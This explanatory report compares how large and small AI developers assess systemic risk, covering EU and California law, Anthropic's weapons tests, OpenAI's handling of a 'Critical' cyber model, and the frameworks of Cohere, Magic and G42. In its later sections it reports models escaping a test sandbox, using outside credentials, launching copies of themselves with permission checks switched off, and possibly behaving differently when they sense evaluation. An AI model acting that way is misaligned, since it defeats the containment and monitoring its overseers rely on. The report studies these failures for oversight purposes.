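# How large and small AI developers differ in assessing systemic risk

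## What is a systemic risk assessment, and which developers count as large or small?

In a systemic risk assessment, the developer of a general-purpose AI model identifies how the model could harm society at large, tests whether it could, and decides what to do about it. General-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, can perform many different tasks, and other companies can build them into their own products. Some developers publish long accounts of their assessments with each major release, while others publish very little. People often describe this as a divide between large and small companies, which is roughly right under some definitions of "large" and wrong under others.

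### Systemic risk and catastrophic risk

Two laws define the central terms, and their drafters drew the boundary in different places.

The EU AI Act's *Article 3* defines a systemic risk as one specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The risk must also have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable damage to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Finally, it must be able to spread at scale along the value chain, from the model into the products that other firms build on it. The definition sets no minimum number of deaths or amount of financial loss. Regulators use a numerical threshold only to classify models. Under the EU AI Act's *Article 51*, a model is presumed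 to have high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP), the arithmetic steps used to measure training compute.

Financial regulators use "systemic risk" to mean a failure that cascades from one institution through the whole system. Carey (2025), in *Regulating Uncertainty*, points out that the AI Act extends the term to harms that arise from a model's interaction with society, and argues that lawmakers left companies to decide much of what it covers. The criticism is fair, because two developers can read the definition in good faith and look for different risks.

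California's legislature chose a narrower term and put numbers in it. Senate Bill 53, whose text appears in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an entry in an archive of AI legislation, concerns "catastrophic risk". That is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also take one of three forms:

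- The model gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- With no meaningful human oversight, the model carries out a cyberattack, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it.
- The model evades the control of its developer or user.

Both regimes cover a model that helps someone build a chemical weapon, though California's does so with conditions. An attack that could injure only 30 people, with little damage to property, falls below California's threshold. The law also excludes information that is already public in substantially similar form. The public source must be something other than a foundation model, so a developer cannot excuse its own model by pointing to a competitor's. Europe has no casualty threshold. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and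 colleagues, 2025) contains safety rules that companies can sign up to in order to show compliance with the Act. It lists four risks that every signatory must examine: weapons of the kinds above, loss of control over a model, large-scale cyberattacks, and harmful manipulation. For weapons, a model is within scope if it significantly lowers the barriers for malicious actors.

Suppose thousands of employers screen job applicants with products built on the same model, and the model marks down candidates from one ethnic group. This is a diffuse societal harm, meaning one that builds up over many uses. It falls outside California's definition however many people lose work, because nobody dies, there is no single incident, and none of the three forms fits.

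In Europe it is less clear whether discrimination counts as a systemic risk. The Act's definition mentions both fundamental rights and reach, and Samwald and colleagues include non-discrimination among the examples that signatories must draw on when they list candidate risks. But discrimination is not one of the four named risks. A developer has to analyse it in full only after concluding that it is specific to high-impact capabilities, and could easily argue that it isn't, since much weaker models discriminate too. Some readers of the Act had expected discrimination to rank higher. In *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024) drew four systemic risks from the Act's recitals (disruption of critical sectors, damage to democratic processes, weapons, and harmful bias and discrimination) and asked 76 experts how to reduce them. The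 Code kept only the weapons category intact.

### The steps of an assessment

Companies use different names for the stages, and some run them in parallel. In outline, following the Code, they are these:

1. **Identify the risks.** The developer lists the ways the model could cause large-scale harm, drawing on incident records, research and what is known about similar models.
2. **Model how harm would happen.** For each risk the developer writes out a path from the model to the damage, including who would act and what help they would need.
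3. **Test the model.** The developer's staff or outside specialists run dangerous-capability evaluations, which check whether the model can do something that would enable severe harm.
4. **Compare the results with a threshold.** The developer sets the results against a capability threshold, a level of ability at which it has said that stronger safeguards or a different decision will follow.
5. **Decide.** The developer releases the model, restricts it, adds safeguards or holds it back.
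6. **Report.** The developer records the tests, the results and the reasons for its decision, for a regulator, the public or both.
7. **Monitor after release.** The developer watches for misuse, incidents and unexpected abilities, and reopens the assessment if they undermine its earlier conclusion.

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the Code as requiring a provider that finds a risk unacceptable to add safeguards and repeat the process until every identified risk is acceptable. Signatories run the full process before a model goes on the market. During development, they run lighter checks at trigger points they choose, such as reaching a certain amount of training compute or adding a new group of users.

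Most of the difficulty is in the third step. A test can be a set of exam-style questions, an attempt to break the model's safeguards, or an uplift study, which measures how much better people do at a risky task with the model than without it. Testers also have to draw out the model's full ability, because a model that fails a half-hearted test may succeed for a determined attacker with better tools. Samwald and colleagues therefore ask testers to match the effort of the people they are worried about, and consider at least 20 business days appropriate for most evaluations.

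The same paper gives developers much more latitude in how they express the result. They may report a probability distribution or a single word such as "moderate" or "critical". Two companies can therefore complete all seven steps and do work of very different quality.

### What outsiders can see

Most of the public evidence comes from two kinds of document. One is the frontier safety framework, a company's written policy on how it will identify, test for and respond to catastrophic risks from its models. METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, put a fill-in-the-blanks template for one, with example wording, into the public domain. Its headings range from risk identification and analysis to safeguards, and include an estimate of when the company's models will reach higher risk tiers. Even a very small firm could adapt the wording without much trouble, but carrying out the tests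 it commits to would be harder.

A system card, also called a model card, reports a particular model's tests, risks and safeguards. It describes what the developer did, unlike a framework, in which the developer makes commitments in advance.

The developer writes both documents about itself. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), a study that California's governor requested, observes that developers deliberately disclosed most of the shared information about their practices, whether by choice, by custom or because the law required it. The rest comes from whistleblowers and independent testers. Some assessments reach only the authorities. Signatories of the European Code send their model reports to the EU's AI Office. In California, according to the text in AGORA, large developers give the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the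 risks from using models internally, and the public has no right to see them.

A developer that publishes no system card may have assessed nothing, or it may have assessed something and not disclosed it. Readers can just as easily overestimate an assessment, because a developer can describe weak tests at great length. Almost every comparison between large and small developers compares only what they disclose, so it probably slightly underrates firms that have no one to write reports, though outsiders cannot tell by how much.

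### Four measures of size

"Large" can refer to training compute, revenue, headcount or users. Bommasani and colleagues compare the ways a law might single out developers and show why the choice matters.

**Training compute** is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. A developer can estimate it before training begins and so tell whether a rule will apply, and lawmakers have used it more than any other measure. California set its threshold for a "frontier model" at 10²⁶ operations, ten times the European figure, and counts later fine-tuning towards the total. But compute predicts risk poorly. Training methods are becoming more efficient, developers increasingly spend compute when a model answers questions as well as during training, and the figure doesn't measure how many people use the model.

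**Revenue** shows what a company could afford in principle, but it also includes income unrelated to AI. California counts a frontier developer as "large" if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

People usually judge whether a business is small by its **headcount**. Bommasani and colleagues advise against using this measure in AI policy, because Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI may look relatively small, while a big company in another industry that is only trying out AI looks very large.

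**The number of users** comes closest to measuring how far a harm could spread. One criterion in the AI Act is whether a model has at least 10,000 registered business users. Developers learn the number only after release, and may never learn it for an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download. Users also differ in how much they affect other people, so a few hundred employers who use a model for hiring can affect more lives than many thousands of people who use it to tidy up their emails.

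A fifth property, often confused with these, is closeness to the capability frontier, or how near a developer's best model comes to the best model anyone has built. This is a property of the model, not the company, and neither staff nor revenue guarantees it. The European definition of systemic risk is based on this property and uses compute as a convenient proxy for it.

### Six developers on these measures

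The table places six companies relative to other AI developers, except where it names a different comparison.

| Developer | Large on | Small on | Closeness to the frontier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (US) | Compute, revenue, business customers | Headcount, next to Microsoft | At the frontier |
| Microsoft (US) | Compute, revenue, headcount, reach through its own products | Early access to its reasoning model | Not far behind, by its own account |
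| Naver (South Korea) | Revenue, domestic users | Compute, next to the leaders | Behind |
| DeepSeek (China) | Influence and reach | Headcount, revenue | Among the most capable in March 2025 |
| Mistral (France) | Possibly reach, through open-weight models | Revenue and headcount, next to Microsoft | Behind |
| Cohere (Canada) | None of the four, next to the leaders | Revenue, headcount, consumer users | Behind |

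A developer's classification can quickly go out of date. Anthropic filed a prospectus for a public share sale in October 2026, and Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* gives its revenue as $386 million in 2024, $4.59 billion in 2025 and $16.29 billion in the first half of 2026. Had California's law applied in 2025, Anthropic's 2024 revenue would have put it below the $500 million threshold for large developers, even though in March 2025 Bommasani and colleagues counted its Claude 3.7 Sonnet among the most capable models available.

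Anthropic is clearly no longer small. By September 2026, more than 11,900 customers had each brought in at least $100,000 over twelve months, including more than half of the Fortune 500. The number of business users must be higher, because that figure excludes customers who spend less. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the prospectus, Mowshowitz (2026) puts the company's compute purchase commitments at roughly $800 billion.

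Microsoft was very large by revenue and headcount long before it built its own general-purpose models. Brookings, a Washington think tank, estimates that California's rules for large developers cover about five to eight companies and names Microsoft and Anthropic among them, which implies that both exceed the compute threshold as well as the revenue threshold. But Microsoft is fairly new to building frontier models. Suleyman's *Building a hill-climbing machine* (2026) announced seven in-house models in June. According to Thurrott's *Build 2026* (2026), a news report on the launch, one of them was the company's first reasoning model, and Microsoft claimed that it matched Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, on one coding benchmark. The reasoning model was in private preview with few users, while an image model from the same family was already in PowerPoint, so Microsoft's size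 by number of users depends on which model is counted.

Naver runs South Korea's leading search engine and earns most of its revenue from search, shopping and other services. As with Microsoft, a larger company, its total revenue is therefore a poor guide to what it spends on models or on testing them.

By contrast, Bommasani and colleagues use DeepSeek as their example of a small organisation that built a hugely influential and potentially risky model, and they list its R1 beside the best systems from Google and OpenAI. A rule that exempted firms by headcount could have failed to cover DeepSeek.

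Mistral and Cohere are closest to what most people mean by a smaller developer. They have far less money and staff than Microsoft, and their models trail the leading ones. They still differ in reach. Mistral has released many of its models as open weights, so nobody can count the users of those models. Cohere sells mainly to businesses, and the people its models affect may be its clients' customers and employees, who don't appear in a user count. Brookings names only five companies, so the absence of Mistral and Cohere from its list doesn't show whether California's rules cover them.

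## How do the largest developers assess systemic risk?

Anthropic and OpenAI, both large by training compute and revenue, publish a system card with each major model. Anthropic's work on chemical and biological weapons shows an assessment from threat model to safeguards. OpenAI's handling of GPT-6 Astra shows what a developer changes when it decides a model has crossed a serious threshold.

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September 2026. Its *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 bases its reasoning on weapons largely on a comparison with Claude Mythos 5.1, which the company had assessed three weeks earlier, so the tests of Mythos 5.1 help to explain Anthropic's decisions on both models. Mythos 5.1 and Claude Fable 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards. Anyone can use Fable, while only vetted people and organisations get direct access to Mythos, which blocks fewer requests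 in biology and cybersecurity.

### Two thresholds for weapons

In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, the company defines two capability thresholds for chemical and biological (CB) weapons.

A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain a known weapon with serious potential for catastrophic damage, and to use it.

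CB-2 concerns new weapons. Anthropic regards the scarcity of top experts as the main barrier to developing them. A model reaches CB-2 if a well-resourced team could use it in place of one of the few world-leading specialists at every stage from designing the agent to spreading it.

Making such a weapon takes many steps, and a group can fail at any of them. Anthropic therefore gives more weight to whether a model can help someone complete long tasks than to whether it will answer a single dangerous question.

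Refusals can also keep testers from seeing what a model can do. For the red-teaming and the automated CB-1 tests, Anthropic used an earlier "helpful-only" version of Mythos 5.1, which lacked the usual training to refuse harmful requests. Even this version sometimes refused or underperformed, though Anthropic believes the effect on its conclusions was small.

### The automated tests

Anthropic ran three kinds of automated test for CB-1. The first consists of two long virology tasks in which the model designs a complex process for acquiring a pathogen. Anthropic developed these with Deloitte, Signature Science and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio. The second, the Virology Capabilities Test, consists of multiple-choice questions, some with images. The third measures whether the model can design DNA fragments that would assemble into a dangerous virus and still get past DNA suppliers' screening.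 For each test, Anthropic set a benchmark above which it treats a result as notable.

| Test | Benchmark | Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Long virology task 1 | Above 0.80 | 0.81 |
| Long virology task 2 | Above 0.80 | 0.87 |
| Virology Capabilities Test | 0.221, the experts' average | 0.58 |
| DNA screening evasion | All five criteria for all ten pathogens, by at least one method | All five criteria for one pathogen |

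Mythos 5.1 passed every benchmark except the last, and it scored more than twice the experts' average on the multiple-choice test. The DNA result is less reassuring than it looks because the automatic grader may pass designs that would not work in a laboratory and reject some that would. Anthropic plans to retire that test for this reason.

For CB-2, Anthropic worked with Dyno Therapeutics, a biotechnology company. One test compares the model's performance at designing RNA sequences with that of 57 people whom Dyno has tested since 2018, drawn from the top of the American job market for machine learning in biology. In the other, the model predicts whether altered versions of a virus's outer shell will still package their contents. Both tasks measure skills that a designer of new biological agents would need, though neither involves making a weapon.

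### The experts' results

Anthropic also asked specialists in chemical and biological defence, virology and biosecurity to develop catastrophic scenarios with the model. They rated its help from 0 (nothing beyond textbooks or a simple web search) to 4 (rare insights on the level of a world-leading expert).

Two chemistry experts found the model comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, and a third gave it 0. The biologists' median score was 2, which means that the model's help saves an expert meaningful time. Those who had also tried the previous model, Mythos 5, rated the new one as equal or worse. No expert has yet given any Anthropic model a 4. The chemists' disagreement suggests that the ratings depend heavily on which expert questions the model, and the panel is too small to average out those differences.

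Frontier Design Group, an outside organisation, ran an exercise that bears more directly on CB-2. It paired five PhD biologists with experts in using language models and gave the teams 16 hours to plan a defence against a hypothetical engineered crop disease. Two teams had plant pathologists and three had general microbiologists. The pathologist teams scored slightly higher overall, but the graders could not reliably tell the two groups' work apart, and the best microbiologist team beat one pathologist team on every measure.

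This is some evidence that the model can make up for missing expertise, at least on a defensive task. But there were only five teams, and all of them had the model. Seven of nine participants thought they could not have finished without it, which is weaker evidence than a comparison with a group working without the model, as a proper uplift study would include. Anthropic listed two biology uplift trials in its card for Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier model, but now reserves the right to skip such trials for models that do not advance the frontier.

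The strongest evidence against CB-2 came from the model's mistakes. Reviewers found scaling errors of a factor of ten or more, guessed dose figures, and a tendency to converge on the same design whatever the prompt. The model also gave optimistic plans and revised them only when a user objected. People who knew how to challenge it caught more of these errors, while others carried them forward. A team that uses the model because it has no specialist may therefore have nobody who can tell when the model is wrong.

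### The decision and the safeguards

In the summary of the Mythos 5.1 card, Anthropic states that the model has CB-1 capabilities. But in the detailed section, it says this is hard to determine and that it treats the model as CB-1 out of caution. The same safeguards apply in either case.

Anthropic decided, with some uncertainty, that Mythos 5.1 does not reach CB-2, because the model has weak original ideas, poor strategic judgement and poor calibration, and makes errors that take an expert to catch. In June 2026, Anthropic had made the same decision about Mythos 5, even though it judged that the model, without safeguards, could significantly help well-resourced attackers. It described that decision as "much less clear" than for earlier models.

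The company reached the same decision on Opus 5.5, which differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 and had not improved on several of its disqualifying weaknesses, and again in November on Mythos 5.2. Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes the results of a larger exercise from that model's card. Graders estimated that the participants' work would have taken 15 working days without the model, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5, but no submission scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz agrees that the model falls short of CB-2 but doubts that these methods would catch a sudden jump in advance.

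For models that it treats as CB-1, Anthropic screens conversations in real time with classifiers, controls who can get an exemption, pays people who report flaws, and has plans for responding quickly when someone finds a way around the safeguards. It also protects the models' weights against theft. Anthropic decided that Mythos 5, Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5 did not reach CB-2, but it still restricted their use for biology research that could serve both medicine and weapons. Because these extra restrictions are already in place, the uncertainty in that decision matters less.

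Those restrictions also block legitimate scientists. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% in August to reduce false alarms, while still barring work such as virology and toxicology. Organisations doing biomedical research can apply for fuller access (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

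A system card describes a model's safeguards at launch, but developers can adjust them afterwards. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) describes an independent check on such changes that uses 542 biology prompts, ranging from benign questions to topics that SecureBio thinks developers should restrict. Between 6 October and 5 November, SecureBio ran the prompts on models from ten developers. Most results barely changed, but one Anthropic model went from answering about 37% of the benign questions to answering 57%.

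### How OpenAI handled a "Critical" model

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra, then unreleased, had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in its frontier safety framework. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company concluded this the night before, based on expert assessments and a few days of internal tests that showed large advances in coding and cybersecurity.

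OpenAI then gathered more evidence. In *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, it concluded that Astra did meet the threshold, the first of its models to do so. OpenAI defines a Critical model as one that, with the right tools and access, can find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

OpenAI began releasing Astra two days later, as OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) records. The Critical label did not keep the model off the market, but it did change how OpenAI developed the model and who could use its strongest abilities:

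- During development, OpenAI isolated the model more strictly, encrypted its saved versions and monitored its use of tools, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026).
- It paused some frontier training for two weeks while it strengthened these controls, as The National CIO Review's *OpenAI’s Astra Model Reaches ‘Critical’ Cybersecurity Level* reports.
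- It offered the advanced cybersecurity functions to a small group of testers first, with wider access to follow through a programme for defenders.
- It accepted that the new safeguards would sometimes interrupt harmless work. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) notes that a flagged task stops altogether when a customer reaches the model through OpenAI's programming interface.

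OpenAI also tested whether the safeguards worked. The National CIO Review reports that Astra refused 91.5% of prohibited requests in tests designed to get around its protections, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Roughly one prohibited request in twelve still succeeded, and OpenAI considers Astra able to attack well-protected systems.

OpenAI has kept editing the assessment since the release. It updated the alignment tests on 22 September and added an appendix a week later on always-on agents that run on the model, according to the change log of the Astra system card (OpenAI, 2026).

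### Who checks the companies' work?

Anthropic runs most of its tests itself but also gives outsiders access before release. Frontier Design, METR and the UK government's AI Security Institute tested the model behind Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) names Frontier Design and METR as outside testers of Opus 5.5.

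The terms of METR's evaluation of Opus 5.5 show how limited an outside test can be. METR (2026) had access to the model for ten business days and tested its capabilities on five tasks. It looked only at whether the model was dramatically speeding up AI research at Anthropic. It did not try to verify that Anthropic had complied with any threshold in its policies, or to judge whether the model had particular alignment properties (how it tends to behave). Anthropic did not pay for the evaluation, which removes one source of pressure, but it could review and edit METR's summary before METR signed off on it.

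Outsiders also don't always test the version released to the public. Mowshowitz notes that METR examined an early version of Mythos 5.2 that was better at AI research than the released one. A finding of low risk should carry over in that case, because METR had the more capable version, but it would not carry over if a company improved a model after the outside test.

Independent testers can still find things the developer has missed. During external testing of Mythos 5.1, one of Anthropic's partners saw the model exploit a flaw in its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, and read files outside. Anthropic rated the incident as low severity and disclosed it. But the company alone makes the final decision on a threshold, and METR's work shows that even a respected evaluator may examine only one part of the evidence.

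### What a small firm would need

Much of this work would be difficult for a developer with few staff and little revenue.

Assessing chemical and biological risks requires specialists. Anthropic drew on experts in virology, chemical defence and biosecurity, and several organisations helped build and run its tests. A general software engineer could run multiple-choice tests, but could not tell whether a plan for producing a pathogen was feasible.

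Long test runs require time and computing power. Anthropic tests several versions of a model during training. For Mythos 5.2, it also ran more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox. The model could solve most of these scenarios only by escaping the sandbox.

**Confidential access for government institutes** requires a firm to set up secure access to an unreleased model, delay the launch until the institute finishes its work, and have staff who can answer its questions. The firm also has to interest the institute, and an institute with limited time will probably choose the most capable models.

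Finally, it would need a security team to protect the helpful-only model from theft, since a model that rarely refuses is useful to thieves as well as testers. Someone also has to run the classifiers after release and respond when users find ways around them.

Some of these needs are smaller if the model is weak. A firm whose model fails the basic virology tasks has little reason to convene a panel of weapons experts, although it still has to run the basic tests first.

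### Weaknesses in the leaders' assessments

A small firm that copied Anthropic or OpenAI exactly would also inherit several problems.

**Many tests are now too easy for the models.** Once a model passes a benchmark, the result gives little indication of how far the model is above the danger level. Anthropic also had this problem outside biology. On a test of running covert influence campaigns, the helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 scored within the range that Anthropic associates with a higher risk tier. The company classed the result as inconclusive because the test used simulated people as targets and appeared to have reached its ceiling.

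Models may also detect that they are being tested. Mythos 5.2 used files or credentials from outside the weakened sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, down from 21% for Mythos 5.1. But Help Net Security reports that the new model's output raised the possibility that it was being evaluated more often than that of other recent Claude models, and Anthropic says this makes its real-world behaviour harder to predict. Some of the improvement could therefore be specific to tests, which makes the low escape rate less reassuring. Anthropic also relies on outside testing, monitoring during training and studies of the model's internal workings.

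**The companies are vague about how much risk they accept.** Anthropic describes the remaining risk from CB-1 weapons as low but not negligible, which readers have no way to check. Mowshowitz argues that the company collects a lot of data and then decides by feel. He thinks the decisions are usually good, but wants to know what result would have changed them.

A numerical threshold doesn't entirely solve this. Anthropic has one for AI research, which a model reaches if the company observes or expects a doubling in the pace of its progress. For Mythos 5.2, Mowshowitz cites a central estimate of 1.88 times, with a plausible range of 1.62 to 2.28. Anthropic concluded in the system card that the model did not reach the threshold. But a day after the release, it stated in an update to its share prospectus that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. The company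 can also change its thresholds, and its *Risk Report* (2026) lists changes to those for AI research and novel weapons. Such changes may have good technical reasons, but they make it harder to hold a company to its earlier promises.

**Few of the tests are designed to find unknown risks.** Anthropic's weapons assessment starts from two threats the company has already described, and each test measures progress towards one of them, so the tests could all miss an unexpected route to harm. The card also describes broader searches, in which Anthropic audits the model for surprising behaviour and monitors how its own staff use it. The monitoring caught very rare cases in which Mythos 5.1 launched copies of itself with permission checks switched off. Monitoring is useful, but it can reveal risks only after people have started using the model.

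### Weaker promises to pause

Several leading developers once promised to stop development if a model became too dangerous to handle. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, reviewers for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped such commitments. The reviewers accused them of "moving the goalposts". The institute has long argued for aggressive action on AI, and its panel includes prominent critics of the industry, so the tone is unsurprising. The finding concerns changes to published policies, so it is easier to check than most of the panel's judgements.

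Axios quotes no explanation from the four companies. Anthropic's revised policy suggests that its main reason was competition. Semafor reported in February 2026, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. A developer that pauses alone may let a less careful rival take the lead, which makes nobody safer. But every company in a close race can make the same argument, so the promise to pause lapses when several of them have dangerous models at once, which is when a pause would matter most.

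Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in September that AI should advance slowly enough for safety practices to stay ahead of capabilities, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI* (2026). He presented this as compatible with staying competitive with China.

Companies can pause without having promised to. OpenAI did so for two weeks while it prepared Astra, but it decided when to stop and when its new controls were good enough to resume.

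## What do smaller developers do?

Most developers outside the leading group have never published a promise to pause or any other policy on catastrophic risk. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a running list of frontier safety frameworks, had twelve entries in December 2025. Eight came from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and Nvidia, and the other four came from Cohere, Magic, Naver and G42, which train their models with far less compute. "Smaller" refers to training compute here because several of the firms below are large by revenue.

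### Who has published a framework

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, a number of AI companies agreed to publish frameworks for severe risks. By December 2025, METR counted six that had not yet done so: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu (now Z.ai). Two very large signatories had only partly met the commitment. IBM had summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices.

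The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) has later evidence on four developers, up to 3 June 2026. Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek still had no published framework, and the institute's first recommendation to Mistral was to publish one. Of the four, only Mistral and Z.ai had promised to publish a framework, and they had made that promise two years earlier.

| Developer | Promised a framework | Public framework | Type of organisation |
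|---|---|---|---|
| Cohere | Yes | Since February 2025 | Start-up |
| Magic | Yes | Since 2024 | Start-up |
| Naver | Yes | Since June 2024, new version July 2026 | Large internet company |
| G42 | Yes | Since February 2025 | Large technology group |
| Mistral | Yes | None by June 2026 | Start-up |
| Z.ai (Zhipu) | Yes | None by June 2026 | AI company |
| MiniMax, 01.AI, Inflection AI | Yes | None by December 2025 | AI companies |
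| Technology Innovation Institute | Yes | None by December 2025 | State-backed research institute |
| Alibaba Cloud | No | None by June 2026 | Part of Alibaba |
| DeepSeek | No | None by June 2026 | Offshoot of a hedge fund |

Company size doesn't reliably predict which developers in this table have published a framework. Magic, a start-up, published one within months of the summit, while Alibaba Cloud, part of one of China's largest companies, has not published any.

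Some of the missing documents may exist but be unpublished. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) note in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that signatories of the European Code must give their frameworks to the EU AI Office, whereas California requires large frontier developers to publish theirs. A developer could therefore meet the European requirement without having a document on METR's list.

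### Cohere's framework

Cohere's business customers use its language models for work such as searching financial records and answering employees' questions about company policy. Cohere raised $500 million at a valuation of $6.8 billion, according to Digital Watch's *Cohere secures $500m funding to expand secure enterprise AI*. Anthropic has committed more than a hundred times the amount Cohere raised to buying compute.

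Cohere's framework (2025) starts with how customers use its models. The company divides risks into malicious use, such as generating code for cybercrime, and harmful outputs in ordinary use, such as an inaccurate answer that hurts a person or group. It then rates how likely and how severe each harm would be in a business setting.

| Harm | Example | Likelihood | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | Summarising résumés for hiring managers | High | High |
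| Insecure code | Writing code for a company's developers | Medium to high | Medium to high |
| Child sexual abuse material | Prompting a writing assistant for abusive stories | Low | Very high |
| Malware | Prompting a model for code that spreads malware | Low | High to very high |

Cohere rates malicious use as unlikely because employers usually control how staff use company systems. It acknowledges that the same models in a consumer chatbot would have a different risk profile.

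Cohere rates discrimination as the most likely of the four harms. Its assessment therefore gives a prominent place to a diffuse societal harm, a kind that California's law doesn't cover and the European Code lets developers leave out. Readers concerned mainly with hiring may learn more from Cohere's framework than from a long assessment of biological risks.

Cohere's tests follow the same priorities. It tests new versions of its models on public benchmarks such as BOLD, which measures bias in generated text, and publishes the results. Its staff attack the models to find weaknesses, sometimes with outside groups such as Humane Intelligence. In one exercise, testers changed the wording of safety instructions to see whether a model would still follow them, and Cohere turned the results into a test for later versions. Before a major release, an independent firm tries to break into the software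 package that customers run the model in.

Cohere's chief executive has delegated the final decision to the chief scientist. The company considers a model ready if the tests show "no significant regressions" compared with the versions it has already launched, and calls this its "bright line".

This rule is simple and takes little work to apply. It works reasonably well for a harm such as bias, which Cohere already measures and wants to keep from getting worse. But it would not catch a new danger. If the next model were much better at chemistry and could help someone make a nerve agent, its bias and security scores might not fall, so it could still pass. Small declines could also build up over several releases, since the rule forbids only significant ones and compares each model only with Cohere's own earlier work.

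### Why Cohere leaves out catastrophic risks

Cohere describes other companies' frameworks as focused on risks such as radiological and nuclear weapons, autonomy, and self-replication. These companies set thresholds for dangerous abilities and treat a model that reaches one as an unacceptable risk. Cohere instead limits its own assurance work to risks that are "known, measurable, or observable today". It doesn't deny that the other risks could matter in the long run.

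Cohere argues that research on whether such abilities will arise, and whether they would lead to real harm, is immature and often opaque. It says many studies lack a clear account of how the harm would happen or a developed way of measuring it.

Cohere's main example is biology, where it argues that existing studies examine access to information but ignore the other steps an attacker would need to take, such as obtaining materials and doing laboratory work. It also argues that these studies don't systematically compare language models with other sources of information, such as the internet. If an attacker could find the same protocol with a search engine, a model that provides it adds little risk. Cohere names radiological and nuclear weapons when it describes the approach it rejects, but its reasoning also applies to biological weapons.

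Cohere was right that many early studies were weak. Even Anthropic's recent exercise on crop disease lacked the comparison that Cohere asks for, because every team had the model.

But weak evidence is a reason to run better tests, and a developer is best placed to run them on its own model. An uplift study can answer Cohere's second complaint by giving one group the model and another group only the internet. The long virology tasks that Anthropic uses partly answer the first, because they require more than looking up information.

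A rule that admits only observed risks would also keep a risk such as an engineered pathogen out of the assessment until the harm had started. Stelling and colleagues point out that aviation and other dangerous industries developed many of their safety practices by learning from accidents. But the first accident with an engineered pathogen could be irreversible or global.

A better defence would be that Cohere's models trail the leaders and are too weak to help much with weapons, which Cohere could show with a few inexpensive tests. Its framework includes no such tests and sets no level of ability at which Cohere would begin them. The argument about business customers doesn't cover some models whose weights Cohere has released for research, because no employer supervises the people who download them. SaferAI, the organisation behind Stelling and colleagues' study, gave Cohere the lowest score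 of the twelve companies it examined.

### Frameworks with a trigger

Magic, a start-up that builds coding models, took catastrophic risks seriously but postponed the expensive evaluations for them. Its AGI Readiness Policy covers cyberattacks, automated AI research, models that copy themselves and spread, and help with biological weapons. Once a model scores above 50% on LiveCodeBench, a public set of programming problems, Magic must add a full set of dangerous-capability evaluations to the policy before it develops the model much further or releases it to the public. If the evaluations aren't ready in time, Magic has promised to halt development until they are.

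This commitment is much clearer than Cohere's, because anyone with access to a Magic model could run the benchmark and check whether the company had committed to more tests. Programming skill is also a sensible early sign of ability in cyberattacks and AI research, but a poor one for biology, since a model could be mediocre at code and still be strong in virology. Coding models have improved so much since 2024 that a competitive new model would probably score above 50%. This makes the trigger cautious now, and a firm in Magic's position should expect to need the full tests from the outset.

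G42, a technology group in Abu Dhabi, wrote a framework that looks more like those of the leading laboratories. METR and SaferAI helped to shape it, and SaferAI later graded it. The National (2025) reported the framework's launch in February 2025 and the appointment of a governance board under the company's chief responsible AI officer, Andrew Jackson.

G42 sets capability thresholds for two risks, biological weapons and automated cyberattacks, and lists autonomous operation and advanced manipulation as possible additions. It pairs these thresholds with two ladders of four levels each:

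- The deployment ladder limits misuse. It begins with basic safeguards and adds real-time monitoring and prompt filters at level 2. Level 3 brings phased releases and tests by people trying to defeat the safeguards, and level 4 is for high-stakes models.
- The security ladder protects a model's weights from theft. A level 1 model poses no significant security risk, so G42 could release it openly, while a level 3 model needs encryption and the approval of several people for access.

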